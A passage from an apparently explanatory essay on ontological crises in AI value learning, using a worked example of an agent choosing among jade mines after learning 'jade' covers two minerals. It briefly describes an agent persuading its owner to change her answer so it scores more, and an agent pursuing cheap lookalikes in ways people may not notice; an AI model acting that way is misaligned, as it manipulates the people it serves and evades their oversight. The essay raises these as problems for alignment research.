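
that is, when p is below 0.2. Here it is 0.3.

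An agent that looks only at the worst case would also choose B, which yields 80 on every reading, while A and C might each yield nothing. But if B held only 60 kg, A would have the highest average, while B would still have the best worst case.

### Whether the agent may average

Averaging is the usual way to act under uncertainty about a fact. Suppose the owner had a definite stone in mind and wrote it down in a letter that the agent hasn't read. The credences are then about what the letter says. An agent that could read it first would open the best mine for each answer and expect

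0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 150 = 104,

which is 24 more than it expects from opening B now. It should be willing to give up to 24 units to read the letter.

If the owner never settled the matter, there is no letter to find, and a credence of 0.5 can't be the chance that "both minerals" is true. It might instead be the chance that the owner would decide that way if asked. The agent can average over her possible answers, but it may also be able to influence which one she gives. An agent that persuades her that appearance is all that matters can score 150 from mine C, even if her own answer would have allowed it only 100 or 80. Arbital therefore says researchers would need to show, among other things, that the agent treats the boundaries of what it values as a matter of history and not as something its actions can change.

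Arbital also advises against averaging over ambiguous matches as if one of them were the true one. It recommends asking the programmers, especially when the matches lead to different plans, as they do with the three mines. If nobody is available to ask, the agent still has to open a mine or leave all three shut, and B is easy to defend.

The average also requires a common scale for the readings, which no chemical test can determine. One unit per kilogram seems natural because the old goal used that rate, but there are other ways to carry the goal over. Suppose the agent already owns 100 kg of stones, which it scored at 100, and only 80 kg turn out to be nephrite. To keep the collection's score at 100 on the nephrite-only reading, it would have to count each kilogram of nephrite as 1.25 units, and B's expected value would rise to 86. If it had some reason to count a kilogram as only half a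 unit on that reading, A would have the higher expected value, at 70 to B's 68.

On a fourth reading, "jade" names nothing because it was supposed to name a single mineral. Adding this reading does not change the order of the expected values. Even if the agent gave it a credence of 0.9 and reduced the other credences in proportion, the values would be 7, 8 and 3.

### Five policies

The agent could also follow a policy for extending old concepts.

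| Policy | Mine it opens | What the agent has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| follow microstructure | A or B | how fine a difference counts |
| follow the surface role | C | which surface properties count |
| ask why the owner valued jade | A, B or C | the owner's reasons |
| defer | A, B or C | whom to ask, and how |
| stay uncertain | B, or none yet | which readings to take seriously |

Judging jade by its microstructure protects the owner from fakes. But an agent that has to match the microstructure of past samples has no single standard to apply if those samples had two, and the interlocking crystals that both minerals share would give it a third. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a quantity inferred in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. In the exact case, applied to two chips from the same stone, they require that an observer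 can work out the quantity from either chip alone, and that once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one chip from the other. While people knew only how the stones looked and wore, "jade or not" could meet both conditions. Once they can measure density, it fails the second, because even when they know a stone is jade, they can learn from one chip whether the other will be as dense as jadeite or as light as nephrite. "Which mineral" comes closer to meeting both, so the mineral names translate reliably between models, but the agent's score was defined in terms of "jade".

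An agent that values whatever fills jade's surface role doesn't have to decide how finely to divide stones. A commenter on Dai's post proposed a similar policy, which scores the world by how the old model would have interpreted it. But under this policy, anything that would have fooled the agent counts as much as jade, so it may pursue lookalikes if they are cheaper to manufacture than jade is to mine. People might not notice the change. Armstrong, whom Pärnpuu cites, thinks an ontological crisis is most dangerous when the new goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people find that hard to detect.

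Asking why the owner valued jade often gives the clearest answer. If she sells thin-walled vases, she needs toughness, and either mineral will do. If she wants the stone that her ancestors carved before jadeite arrived, only nephrite will do. If she is decorating a shop window, the lookalike will do too. Her reasons can also guide the agent in cases she has never thought about. People care about far more than their actions can reveal, so a machine has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

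Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value the second thing as they did the first. People who valued warmth for its own sake would go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. But suppose they had used "heat" for both chilli peppers and fires. They might decide that there are two valuable kinds of heat, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. The rule gives no way to choose between these outcomes, and the same problem arises with jade because the word covers two minerals.

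The article does help when a value rests on a false theory. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and came to think that the fluid was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, they can go back to the feeling they had before they adopted it, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, such as electricity. An owner who prized jade because she thought it cured kidney disease could likewise ask what she liked about the stone before anyone told her that. But she may find that she valued jade for itself, and then the policy gives her no further guidance. Arbital suggests asking what someone would have valued if she had always known the facts. For jade, the answer may depend on where she grew up, since buyers in Hong Kong and mineralogists in Paris have known the same facts but disagreed about what counts as jade.

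Deferring again relies on the division of linguistic labour, so the agent has to know which experts to consult and how to identify the people it should ask. Arbital points out that if an agent defines its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, a new theory of physics could leave it unsure who they are. A commenter on the page blames this on writing definitions by hand. An agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could repeat the process under the new theory. That is a good reason not to write the definition by hand, but image classifiers also learn from experience, and their training examples still fit several rules. Engineers can use disagreements among such rules to choose which stones to ask the owner about.

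Staying uncertain is attractive when little is lost by waiting. If the agent can lease all three mines for a year while the owner thinks, it should pay up to 24 units for the lease, provided she will answer within the year. This fits Armstrong's proposal that an agent should become more conservative as its goal splinters. But a cautious agent's choice depends on which readings are on its list. Suppose someone adds the reading that only nephrite from the rivers around Hetian is jade. None of the mines has any, so every mine now scores zero in the worst case, and an agent that looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer any of them. An agent that averages over the readings would be nearly unaffected if it gave the new one little credence. An agent that waits until no further reading is possible will never dig, because closer study of the minerals will always reveal more distinctions.

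### When two valued stones are one mineral

A merge creates the opposite problem. Suppose the agent values a red stone, V, at 3 units per kilogram and a brown stone, W, at 1 unit, and then learns that both are the same mineral, M, with different impurities. Under Arbital's default rule, M should now be worth both 3 units, because V consists of M, and 1 unit, because W does too.

If the new model drops colour altogether, de Blanc's formula gives a compromise. Suppose M translates to V with probability 0.2 and to W with probability 0.8. Each kilogram is then worth

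0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units.

A collection with one part V to four parts W keeps its total score, but 10 kg of pure V falls from 30 units to 14. An agent that used to demand 3 kg of W for 1 kg of V would now swap them kilogram for kilogram.

Dropping the colour would usually be a mistake. A good mineral theory explains why the stones look different, so a model that still predicts sensor readings has separate states for red M and brown M, and the agent can keep both old scores. Jewellers did something similar when they kept the names "ruby" and "sapphire". In this respect a merge is easier than a split, which reveals a difference that nobody had noticed and that the old scores don't cover.

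Some goals do depend on the number of kinds. Suppose a museum gives its agent 10 units for each kind of mineral in the collection. With one V and one W, the agent scored 20 before the discovery. If it follows microstructure, it now scores 10, though it has lost no stones. The score should stay at 20 if the museum wanted to show visitors as many different-looking stones as possible, but if it wanted to illustrate the chemistry of the Earth's crust, the correct score was always 10.

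The policies also differ over what the agent may do to the stones. Suppose a buyer offers a small premium for M as a powder, and grinding removes the difference in colour. An agent that values only the mineral would grind everything, but one that values V for its red colour would lose most of what it valued by doing so. An agent that doesn't yet know which of these its owner wants can sell the brown stones as powder and leave the red ones whole until she decides.
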